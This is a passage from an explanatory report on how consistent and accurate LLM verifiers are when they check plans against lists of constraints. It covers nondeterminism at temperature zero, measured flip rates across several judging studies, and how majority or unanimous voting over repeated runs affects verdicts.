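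### How small flip rates add up across a list

If each verdict independently has a 5% chance of differing between two runs, the probability that all the verdicts on a ten-constraint list match is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the shortest list in BankerVerifierBench, which has 67 constraints, the probability is about 3%.

Flips, like errors, probably aren't independent, so complete lists will match more often than these figures suggest. If all ten verdicts always flipped together, the list would match 95% of the time.

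The overall verdict can be more stable than the verdicts on individual constraints. If the verifier marks the castle visit as failed in every run, it always rejects the trip, even if its other verdicts change. But when those verdicts change, the planner receives different feedback and may rewrite different parts of the trip.

A faultless plan has no constraint that the verifier reliably marks as failed. If two runs disagree on a satisfied constraint 5% of the time, and the verifier usually passes it, then the verifier wrongly fails it in about 2.6% of runs. A plan that meets ten such constraints is then accepted 77% of the time, so two runs disagree about whether to accept it 35% of the time.

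### Why verdicts still vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same request should always produce the same text. In practice, hosted models often give different answers. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to how servers group requests.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers as *floating-point* values, which have a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

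The calculations a language model uses to produce its scores generally avoid operations whose results depend on the order in which a graphics chip's cores finish. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against a common explanation for why verdicts vary at temperature zero, which is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the chip adds their results in a different order each time.

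The *batch*, the group of requests that the server processes together, changes from run to run. Its size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. With a large batch, each core can handle a whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which can slightly change the scores.

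These tiny changes matter when two tokens have almost equal scores. At temperature 0, there is no random draw, and the model picks the token with the higher score. If "pass" leads by 0.001 and rounding shifts the gap by 0.002 toward "fail", the verdict switches from pass to fail. At temperature 1, the same shift lowers the probability of a pass by only 0.0005.

In longer answers, a near tie at any point can change the text that follows. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 answers were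 identical.

*Expert routing* is another suspected cause. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) names both routing and batching as sources of variation. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can process from a batch, so other people's requests can affect which experts handle a token. But routing doesn't always add variation of its own. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and its answers became identical once its calculations no longer depended on batch size.

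*Prefix caching*, like batching, can change the order of calculations. A server saves its work on the start of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts with the same start. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, which ruled out batching effects, and found that reusing saved work could still change the answer. This matters for verifiers that check one constraint per call, because the calls often share a long opening that contains the instructions and the plan. The server may process that opening in full for the first constraint and reuse the saved work for the rest. If someone repeats the whole list soon afterwards, even the first call may use saved work.

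Setting a *seed*, the starting number for the random draws, doesn't solve these problems. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, but making the calculations repeatable requires changes to the software that runs the model.

### The cost of repeatable calculations

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing *batch-invariant* versions of the main calculations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a test with the smaller model Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

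Later work reduced the average overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the new calculations to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting overhead at about 34%. But as *Same Request, Different Answer* points out, the SGLang developers measured performance with the prefix cache switched off, so their figure is a poor guide to the overhead for a verifier that checks the same long plan many times.

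The slowdown also depends on the workload. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server handling 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and tokens generated per second fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication could take up to 36.2 times as long as the standard version. That is an extreme case for one operation, and Thinking Machines Lab lost only about 20% of performance in its own matrix multiplication test.

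*LLM-42* and *CoRun*, both from 2026, propose methods that need less computation. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed and, only for requests that need repeatable answers, checks the text and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* pads batches to keep their shape constant, because most standard calculations then give a token the same result anywhere in the batch. *LLM-42*'s method could suit a travel company that runs its own models and needs repeatable verdicts but not repeatable first drafts. A customer of a hosted model usually can't change how the provider runs it.

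### How often verdicts change at temperature zero

The most detailed measurements come from *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), in which four models acted as judges and compared answers from ten candidate models with those of a fixed older model. The judges could choose either answer or declare a tie. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times at temperature 0, with the model version and the answers unchanged.

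Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs in which the verdict differs, averaged over all comparisons. Ten runs make 45 pairs. A change from a win to a tie counts as a flip.

| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |

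Gemini, the study's main judge, never changed its verdict in 87.5% of the 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons. In the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, almost the same rate as in the example with a gap of 1 at temperature 1. For close calls, temperature 0 could therefore be about as unpredictable as ordinary random sampling.

These flips had little effect on Gemini's rankings of the ten candidates. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs, although two models lower down sometimes swapped places. Each ranking averages hundreds of verdicts, so most of the flips cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rankings were less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

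Stable rankings are of little help to someone checking a single plan, because there are no other verdicts to average out an error. If the verdict on the castle visit flips between runs, the plan may go to the customer in one run and back for rewriting in another.

The differences between judges are harder to interpret. All four ran on Google's cloud platform, and Ayyagari didn't prevent the platform from returning saved answers. If it returned them more often for Haiku, Haiku would look more stable than it was. Haiku also had a flip rate of about 2.9% in a pilot study, compared with 0.13% in the main test. The pilot used a different output format and compared answers from two related Gemini models, which probably produced more close calls. Ayyagari measured how often verdicts changed but didn't isolate the causes, so batching and expert routing are likely but unproven explanations.

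Exam marking shows similar variation. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three models mark 15 answers from a practice Thai bar exam. Each model marked every answer three times at temperature 0, with a different seed each time. The researchers measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

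| Judge | Agreement between runs | Average standard deviation, out of 10 marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.945 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.877 | 0.39 |

Claude's marks were almost perfectly repeatable, while GPT-5.4 Pro's marks for one answer had a standard deviation of 1.16. The test covered only 15 answers, so the differences between models are uncertain, but it confirms that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical marks.

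Repeatability also depends heavily on the kind of task. Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 short physics answers five times at temperature 0. It gave the same mark in all five runs for 89.4% of the answers, or 93.4% when it could see the correct solution. Most changes were by a single mark. They also had it mark 60 sets of five short essays six times, and no set received the same total in every run. The standard deviation of a set's total across runs averaged about 3 marks out of 100, and some totals varied by as much as 15.

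Essay marking has no exact answer, and several neighbouring marks may have similar scores, so near ties are probably common. Yeadon and colleagues found similar essay results with two hosting companies and concluded that the instability is intrinsic to the model. A fault at one company is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but both companies may have used batching, so the instability could still come from the way servers run the model.

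All three studies test general grading, not lists of constraints. A clear constraint, such as a £400 budget, may produce a larger gap between the two verdicts, and therefore fewer flips, than a comparison of two good answers. Verdicts on a vague constraint, such as politeness, may vary more like essay marks. MCJudgeBench checks constraints one by one, but it measured repeatability at temperature 1. The 5% in the calculations for lists is therefore an illustration, not a measured rate for constraint verdicts.

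### Models with no temperature setting

Some providers no longer let users choose the temperature, especially for models that reason before answering. GPT-5 had no temperature setting when Ramani and colleagues tested it on plans, nor did DeepSeek-Reasoner when Yeadon and colleagues used it.

The rules vary between models, and sometimes between settings of the same model:

| Model | What happens to the user's temperature setting |
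|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Any value other than 1 produces an error |
| GPT-5.2 | It works when the reasoning effort is "none" |
| Kimi K2.6 | The user can't change it |
| Claude Opus 4.7, through OpenRouter | The system ignores it |

The two OpenAI entries come from developers' posts on the company's forum. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes the error message for GPT-5 nano, and *Request for Compatibility Matrix* includes a table of the settings each model accepts. The other entries come from the documentation of Kimi and of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Newer models can behave differently from older ones in the same family. According to another forum thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature if the user doesn't specify a reasoning setting,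 but GPT-5.5 does not.

Some systems ignore the temperature setting without returning an error, which can mislead users and researchers. In a wider part of the Thai study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues used OpenRouter and set the temperature to 0 for 23 more judges, including Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter ignores temperature for that model, so its verdicts probably came from ordinary sampling. Operators therefore have to run the same check several times to find out how repeatable a verifier is.

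Choosing temperature 0 can also mean giving up reasoning. GPT-5.2 lets users set the temperature only when reasoning is off, and it was less accurate without reasoning in MCJudgeBench. Its verdicts might become more repeatable, but more of them would probably be wrong.

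## Do lower temperatures make verdicts more consistent or more accurate?

Lowering the temperature usually makes a verifier's verdicts more repeatable, but it doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Accuracy hardly changed in most tests, and in one test two small models were more accurate at temperature 1 than at 0.

Few studies measure both consistency and accuracy at more than one temperature, so most of the evidence covers one outcome or the other.

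### How often constraint verdicts change at temperature 1

The closest evidence on lists of constraints comes from MCJudgeBench. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times at temperature 1 on all 653 constraints, keeping the prompt and the answers fixed. They counted a constraint as changed if its label (*yes*, *partial* or *no*) differed in any of the five runs. They also calculated how often two runs disagreed, using all ten pairs of runs.

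| Judge | Any change in five runs | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 14.1% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 7.4% | 3.6% |
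| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 14.8% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 24.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4% | 18.1% |

The two small open models at the bottom were far less stable than the commercial ones. If the verdict on each constraint changed independently of the others, two runs on a list of five constraints would agree on every verdict about 88% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, but only 37% of the time with Llama 3.2 3B.

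For every judge, the second column is about half the first, so on the constraints where the verdict changed at all, about half of the pairs of verdicts disagreed. With five verdicts per constraint, one odd verdict makes four of the ten pairs disagree, and a three-to-two split makes six disagree. The changed constraints were therefore a mixture of both, and the judge was nearly evenly split on many of them.

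For most judges, individual verdicts changed most often on instructions with only two constraints, and less often as the number of constraints rose. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list may break the task into clearer parts, while a short one may leave the boundaries between the labels vaguer. GPT-5.2's verdicts were particularly unstable on constraints about facts and about faithfulness to source material.

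These rates probably overstate how often a pass-or-fail verifier changes its verdict. If *partial* counts as a fail, a change from *partial* to *no* leaves the verdict the same.

Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the identical check at temperature 0, so they can't show directly how much a lower temperature would have helped, but they have indirect evidence for the two small models. Rewording the answers at temperature 0 changed 3.6% of Qwen3.5-4B's verdicts and 4.5% of Llama 3.2 3B's, while rerunning the identical check at temperature 1 changed 12.8% and 18.1%. An exact repeat at temperature 0 would presumably change fewer verdicts than rewording did, so most of these models' instability probably came from random sampling.

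The same comparison is uninformative for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because its verdicts were already so consistent at temperature 1 that a lower temperature could make them only slightly more consistent.

### Reasoning can make verdicts less repeatable

Lee and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning, and three were less consistent with reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the most: the number of constraints whose verdict changed at least once across runs rose from about 19 to about 92. By the same calculation as before, two runs on a list of five constraints would match completely 92% of the time without reasoning and 68% of the time with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more consistent with reasoning, by only about three constraints.

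Reasoning still made Haiku more accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how a judge decides borderline constraints, which corrects some verdicts but also makes them vary more between runs.

Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy in these results. Qwen3.5-4B changed its labels on eight times as many constraints as Haiku without reasoning did, yet it was more accurate at temperature 0 (0.853 compared with 0.822). A judge that always answers *yes* scores 0.850, so Qwen3.5-4B was only slightly better than that baseline and Haiku was worse.

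### Fewer flips at temperature 0

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) directly compares the consistency of model judges at two temperatures. The judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions on subjects such as coding, ethics and mathematics. Each judge made every comparison 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0, and could choose either answer or declare a tie. The flip rate is the share of a judge's runs on a question that differ from its most common verdict.

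| Judge | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

The different numbers of runs explain only part of the fall in the flip rate. With fewer runs, chance makes the most common verdict look more dominant than it is. A judge that chose between two answers by tossing a coin would have an average flip rate of 44% over 50 runs but 38% over 10. That effect could lower GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 13.9% to no lower than about 12%, but the measured rate was 7.9%.

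At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict between runs on 7 of the 29 questions. On those seven, an average of about a third of the runs went against the majority verdict. Yagubyan attributes these flips to variation in the service that runs the model, such as rounding and batching.

Another possible cause is the order of the two answers, which Yagubyan randomised between runs. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. If order alone decided the outcome on a question, the flip rate over ten runs would average 38%, close to the rate on GPT-4.1-mini's seven unstable questions. Some of the flips at temperature 0 may therefore have been caused by the changed prompt. A verifier checking one plan against a fixed list doesn't have two answers to reorder, so temperature 0 could make its verdicts more stable than these figures suggest.

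The study was also a deliberately hard test of consistency, because the answers in each pair were of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and many comparisons were close. Even so, most flips at temperature 1 came from a minority of questions. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 10, while each had a flip rate above 20% on 8 others. Both judges were stable on knowledge questions and much less so on coding. Checking whether a trip costs more than £400 is closer to the questions with stable verdicts, but judging whether a message is polite may not be.

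Yagubyan didn't establish which answer in each pair was better, so the experiment can't show whether the more consistent verdicts were also more often correct.

### Why accuracy usually changes so little

If a verifier answers without reasoning, its verdict at temperature 0 is its most probable verdict at temperature 1. A single run at temperature 1 therefore differs from the temperature-0 verdict no more often than two runs at temperature 1 differ from each other. For example, if the verifier passes a solution with probability 0.73 at temperature 1, a single run differs from the temperature-0 verdict 27% of the time, while two runs differ from each other 39% of the time.

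Temperature can't change accuracy by more than the share of verdicts it changes. On MCJudgeBench, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning disagreed on 1.6% of constraints, so lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 could have raised or lowered its accuracy by at most about 1.6 points. The limit is about 4.5 points for GPT-5.2 without reasoning and 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B. These limits are approximate, because each judge labelled a whole list in one output and an early label can influence later ones. But they suggest that temperature matters less for a verifier that is already stable.

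They also assume the worst case, in which every changed verdict moves accuracy in the same direction. In practice, some changes correct errors and others introduce them, so the net effect is usually smaller.

The limit doesn't hold when the verifier reasons before giving a verdict, because it may then give a verdict at temperature 0 that it rarely gives at temperature 1.

### Two small models that did better at temperature 1

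The clearest difference in accuracy comes from a Khan Academy study of school assessment, *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026). Models checked 900 conversations, in which students explained their answers to high-school maths problems, against two or three criteria each. Three trained people had labelled each criterion as met or not met, and the study treated their majority verdicts as correct, which gave 2,100 labels.

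This resembles constraint checking in form. Each call covered one criterion, and the model wrote a reason of up to 25 words before answering true or false. Frohn compared one run at temperature 0 with one at temperature 1, then measured how well repeated runs at temperature 1 agreed with each other. All agreement figures in the table are versions of kappa.

| Judge | Agreement with people, temperature 0 | Agreement with people, temperature 1 | Agreement among three runs, temperature 1 |
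|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.564 | 0.750 | 0.886 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.965 |

Across the four models, accuracy was significantly higher at temperature 1, but the whole improvement came from the two small GPT models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview were almost equally accurate at both temperatures.

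GPT-5.4 Nano's gain at temperature 1 is surprisingly large. If people had marked half of the criteria as met, its kappa values would mean that about 22% of its verdicts were wrong at temperature 0 and 12.5% at temperature 1. At least 9% of its verdicts must then have changed between the two temperatures, yet two runs at temperature 1 would disagree on only about 6%. A different mix of criteria would change all these percentages by roughly the same factor, so the mismatch would remain. GPT-5.4 Mini's gain is smaller and narrowly avoids this mismatch.

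The short written reason may explain this result. At temperature 0, Nano always follows its most probable wording, which may lead it to a verdict it rarely reaches otherwise. But this would have to happen on many criteria, even though Nano's sampled reasons nearly always led to the same verdict. Another difference between the runs, such as a change in how the service ran the model, could also be responsible. Frohn made only one run at temperature 0, and repeating it would help distinguish these explanations.

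Even if the gain at temperature 1 is real, it may not extend to small models in general, because the study covers seven criteria from three maths problems and both models that improved belong to the same family. The study is still good evidence against treating temperature 0 as the safe default for accuracy.

### Tests in which temperature made almost no difference

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested GPT-5.4 at four temperatures on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. In each of 1,753 examples, the judge separately rated four answers to the same question from 1 to 10. It was counted as correct only if it scored the right answer above the other three; a tie for first was an error.

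With a single call per answer and reasoning off, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% at temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. It was 72.5% at temperature 0 and 71.7% at temperature 1, each with a margin of error of about two points. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of temperature on accuracy, but not a difference of a point or two.

The overall figure also combines very different tasks. On the benchmark's precise instruction-following category, which is the closest to constraint checking, GPT-5.4 was right on only 34% of examples at temperature 1, compared with 87% on safety. Lail and Markham don't break down the temperature results by category, so the average could hide a change on precise instructions.

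AgentJudgeBench is closer to plan checking, because its judges score plans for using software tools. Verma and colleagues varied the temperature for Qwen3-32B, which scored plans written by Llama-3.3-70B, and for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored plans written by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The figures below show alignment, or how closely a judge's scores match a program's, when judges could see the reference plan. The row for 0.15 comes from the main experiment, which used that temperature for GPT-OSS-120B. The last row shows the alignment a judge would get by giving every plan full marks.

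| Temperature | Qwen3-32B, easy | Medium | Hard | GPT-OSS-120B, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | – | – | – | 93.1% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| 0.3 | 96.4% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 83.5% |
| 0.7 | 96.4% | 93.4% | 87.2% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 92.9% | 87.0% | 93.1% | 89.7% | 83.6% |
| Always full marks | 96.1% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 74.4% |

Qwen3-32B did better at temperature 0.3 than at 1 on all three difficulty levels, but never by more than 0.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B's alignment barely changed.

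The result for GPT-OSS-120B is more informative than the one for Qwen3-32B. Most of the plans that Qwen3-32B scored were so good that giving every plan full marks would have matched the program almost as well as Qwen3-32B did. Without the reference, Qwen3-32B's alignment was even closer to that baseline, at about 84% on hard requests, so a stable figure there may only mean that it nearly always gave full marks. GPT-OSS-120B beat the baseline by about nine points on hard requests, which shows that it was detecting real faults in the plans, and it did so equally well at every temperature.

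Verma and colleagues didn't test temperature 0. The 0.15 setting is close, but a verdict sampled at 0.15 can still differ from the most probable one if the verdicts' scores are nearly equal.

There is also a little evidence from physics marking. Yeadon and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature 0 and mention that changing the temperature in pilot work didn't seem to affect the marks.

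### Why the studies seem to conflict

The flip rates in these studies can't be compared directly, because each definition gives a different number for the same behaviour. Suppose a verifier passes the travel company's castle visit in 10% of runs and fails it in the other 90%. The common measures would describe its consistency as follows:

| Measure | Who uses it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that differ from the most common verdict | Yagubyan | 10% |
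| Pairs of runs that disagree | Lee and colleagues, Ayyagari | 18% |
| Any change in five runs | Lee and colleagues | 41% |
| Any change in ten runs | Ayyagari | 65% |

The type of task seems to affect consistency at least as much as temperature does. Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts differed in 2.6% of pairs of runs when it checked clear constraints at temperature 1 without reasoning. In Ayyagari's study, they differed in 3.6% of pairs when it did the vaguer task of comparing whole answers at temperature 0. This comparison is rough because the two studies also used different prompts and labels.

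Verdicts can also change between runs while the average stays the same. Suppose a verifier gets 900 of 1,000 verdicts right in one run, then corrects 50 of its 100 errors but makes 50 new ones in the next. Its accuracy is 90% both times, although 100 verdicts have changed. The 0.6-point spread in Qwen3-32B's alignment therefore limits only the variation in its average, though Verma and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on the model's variation between runs. They plan a separate study that would run each judge twice and count the verdicts that change.

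Yagubyan finds that temperature has a large effect, while Verma and colleagues find almost none. Both findings could be true of the same judge, because Yagubyan counts changes in single verdicts and Verma and colleagues average scores over thousands of plans.

The choice of accuracy measure also affects how large a difference appears. Frohn's kappa for GPT-5.4 Nano rose by 0.186, while in a statistical model covering all four judges, accuracy on a typical criterion rose from about 88% to 90%. The second increase looks smaller partly because it averages in judges that didn't improve, and partly because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which makes the same number of corrected verdicts look like a larger gain.

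None of these comparisons reports false acceptances and false rejections separately at each temperature. At a lower temperature, a verifier could catch more violations but also reject more valid solutions, and still have the same overall accuracy. That shift could be important to a company deciding which trips to send to customers.

### Choosing a temperature for plan checking

The finding on consistency probably also applies to checking plans, because it follows from how models sample tokens and appears in quite different tasks. A travel company that runs its verifier at a lower temperature should usually see fewer verdicts change when it checks the same trip repeatedly. The benefit will be largest for a small model or a vague constraint, and close to zero for a strong model checking a clear constraint.

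The accuracy finding is less certain to carry over. The tasks in AgentJudgeBench need only a few tool calls, and the judges don't have to add up a budget or work out whether a visit ends before closing time. Frohn's yes-or-no criteria are closer in form to a list of constraints, but the conversations averaged only about 20 words. Checking a long plan takes more reasoning, so the verdict at temperature 0 has more chances to differ from the usual verdict at temperature 1.

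Using a low temperature can require turning reasoning off. Frohn found this with the GPT-5.4 models, as with GPT-5.2. At temperature 1, a low level of reasoning raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 0.701 to 0.760, while switching to temperature 0 without reasoning raised it only to 0.708. But low reasoning reduced agreement for both Nano and Mini to about 0.70. Google advises against changing the temperature of its Gemini 3 models at all.

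The company can answer this question for its own verifier by running each check several times, at every temperature the model allows, on a set of trips with known faults. Separate counts of false acceptances, false rejections and changed verdicts would show whether the verifier makes fewer errors at lower temperatures or just repeats the same ones more consistently.

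## Does asking the verifier several times help?

Asking the verifier several times helps if its errors change from run to run, because the right verdicts can then outnumber the wrong ones, but not if it makes the same error nearly every time. Two studies from April 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether repeated calls help, partly because they combined the answers in different ways.

### What a majority vote can fix

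Suppose a verifier gives the right verdict on a particular constraint with probability *p*, and its runs are independent. With an odd number of votes *n*, the majority is right with probability

*P*(majority right) = Σₖ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *k* is the number of right votes, the sum covers every *k* above *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* votes are right. With five votes and *p* = 0.7, the chances of three, four and five right votes are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.17, which add up to 0.84.

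| Chance that one verdict is right | Three votes | Five votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Voting pushes the result towards whichever verdict the model gives more often. If that verdict is wrong, more votes make the error more certain.

The formula applies to one constraint at a time, so average accuracy across constraints can't replace *p*. A verifier that judges the same 70 out of 100 constraints correctly in every run has an accuracy of 70%, but voting corrects none of its 30 errors because its votes on each constraint are unanimous.

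Voting also needs some randomness. In the earlier example, the verifier that reasons about the castle visit correctly fails it in 60% of runs at temperature 1 and in none at temperature 0. A majority vote over five runs is correct 68% of the time at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 all five runs repeat the error. For a verifier that answers without reasoning, a majority vote over many runs at temperature 1 converges on the higher-scored verdict, which a single run at temperature 0 already gives.

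### Majority or unanimity?

The travel company could instead accept a plan only if every run passes it. Suppose each run accepts 20% of invalid plans and rejects 10% of valid ones. If the runs are independent, then with three runs the company would accept 0.2³, or 0.8%, of invalid plans, but it would also reject 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of valid ones.

Real errors tend to repeat. Suppose the average error rates stay the same, but the verifier always accepts 10% of the invalid plans and always rejects 5% of the valid ones, and its other errors vary independently from run to run. Three verdicts then give quite different results:

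| Rule | False acceptance, independent | False rejection, independent | False acceptance, some errors repeat | False rejection, some errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Two of three must pass | 10% | 3% | 13% | 6% |
| All three must pass | 0.8% | 27% | 10% | 19% |

If the verifier repeats the same errors on every run, false acceptance can't fall below 10%, however many passes the company requires. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) makes the same point about a blind spot that all the runs share. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the general formula. If *V* is the chance that the verifier accepts a particular invalid candidate, the chance that an invalid candidate passes *t* times in a row is the average of *V*ᵗ over all invalid candidates. As *t* grows, that average depends mostly on the candidates with the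 highest *V*.

Requiring every run to approve the plan works best when the verifier often misses real errors but rarely invents them. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of noticing the problem with the castle's closing time. With five runs, a majority vote catches the problem 16% of the time, while rejecting the plan after any objection catches it 83% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematical proofs. Majority voting hardly changed performance, but when any objection was enough to reject a proof, performance improved steadily as the number of checks rose.

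Their best version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops at the first error it finds. On 300 competition proofs, this cut GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate from about 32% to 16% but raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 14%. Part of the improvement presumably comes from reading smaller pieces more closely rather than from asking again.

Some of the extra rejections were also correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but human graders had accepted, and found that ten contained critical errors. Only four of the objections were nonsense. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense, so the same rule would be a poor choice for a weak verifier. As *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) notes, extra runs under this rule can only add objections.

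Requiring a unanimous pass rejects more correct plans when the list of constraints is long. In the earlier example with independent errors, a verifier that wrongly failed 5% of satisfied constraints had a 51% chance of passing a faultless plan on all 13 checks. Requiring the plan to pass three full runs lowers that to 14%. A majority vote on the overall verdict raises it only to 52%, because each overall verdict is right only about half the time. Taking a majority of three on each constraint and then combining the results raises it to 91%. Voting therefore works better on the separate constraints than on the overall verdict, although repeated errors would shrink this gain too.

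### How many votes are useful?

Peng and colleagues tested majority voting on RuVerBench by having six models each judge the same constraint several times at temperature 1. Voting improved balanced accuracy modestly on research reports and more on coding records, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. The errors that remained were mostly ones the model made consistently.

Yagubyan measured how many repeated verdicts, or votes, it takes to match a model's majority verdict when it compares two answers. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three votes, and reaching 95% took eleven. On the 15 questions with the least stable verdicts, reaching 90% took 15 votes. These figures measure agreement with the model's own usual verdict, which may be wrong.

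The largest gains come from Lail and Markham, who averaged each answer's score out of 10 over repeated calls. At temperature 1, accuracy rose as follows:

| Judge | One call | Two calls | Three calls | Five calls | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

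Averaging eight calls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 4.6 points at temperature 0, from 72.5% to 77.1%, and by 9.8 points at temperature 1. Single calls were about equally accurate at both temperatures, so the extra randomness helped only when several scores were averaged. The gain at temperature 0 shows that scores varied between calls even at that setting, since averaging identical scores would have changed nothing.

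Frohn found almost no benefit from taking several votes when models checked students' explanations against yes-or-no criteria. Going from one vote to seven at temperature 1 raised agreement with people, measured by kappa, by 0.007 to 0.013 for the four models, and the gain in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Frohn argues that single calls were already too consistent for voting to help.

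### Why the two studies disagree

Voting over several runs can change accuracy by no more than the share of verdicts on which two runs disagree. In Frohn's study, that share would be only about 2% to 6%, depending on the model, if students met half of the criteria. The models must therefore have repeated many of their errors from run to run.

In Lail and Markham's study, an answer's score didn't vary much across calls either, with a standard deviation averaging about 0.3 points out of 10. But averaging several calls can separate answers that a single call scores equally, because the average needn't be a whole number. The study counted a tie for first place among the four answers as an error, and such ties occurred on 20.4% of examples with one call and 4.5% with eight.

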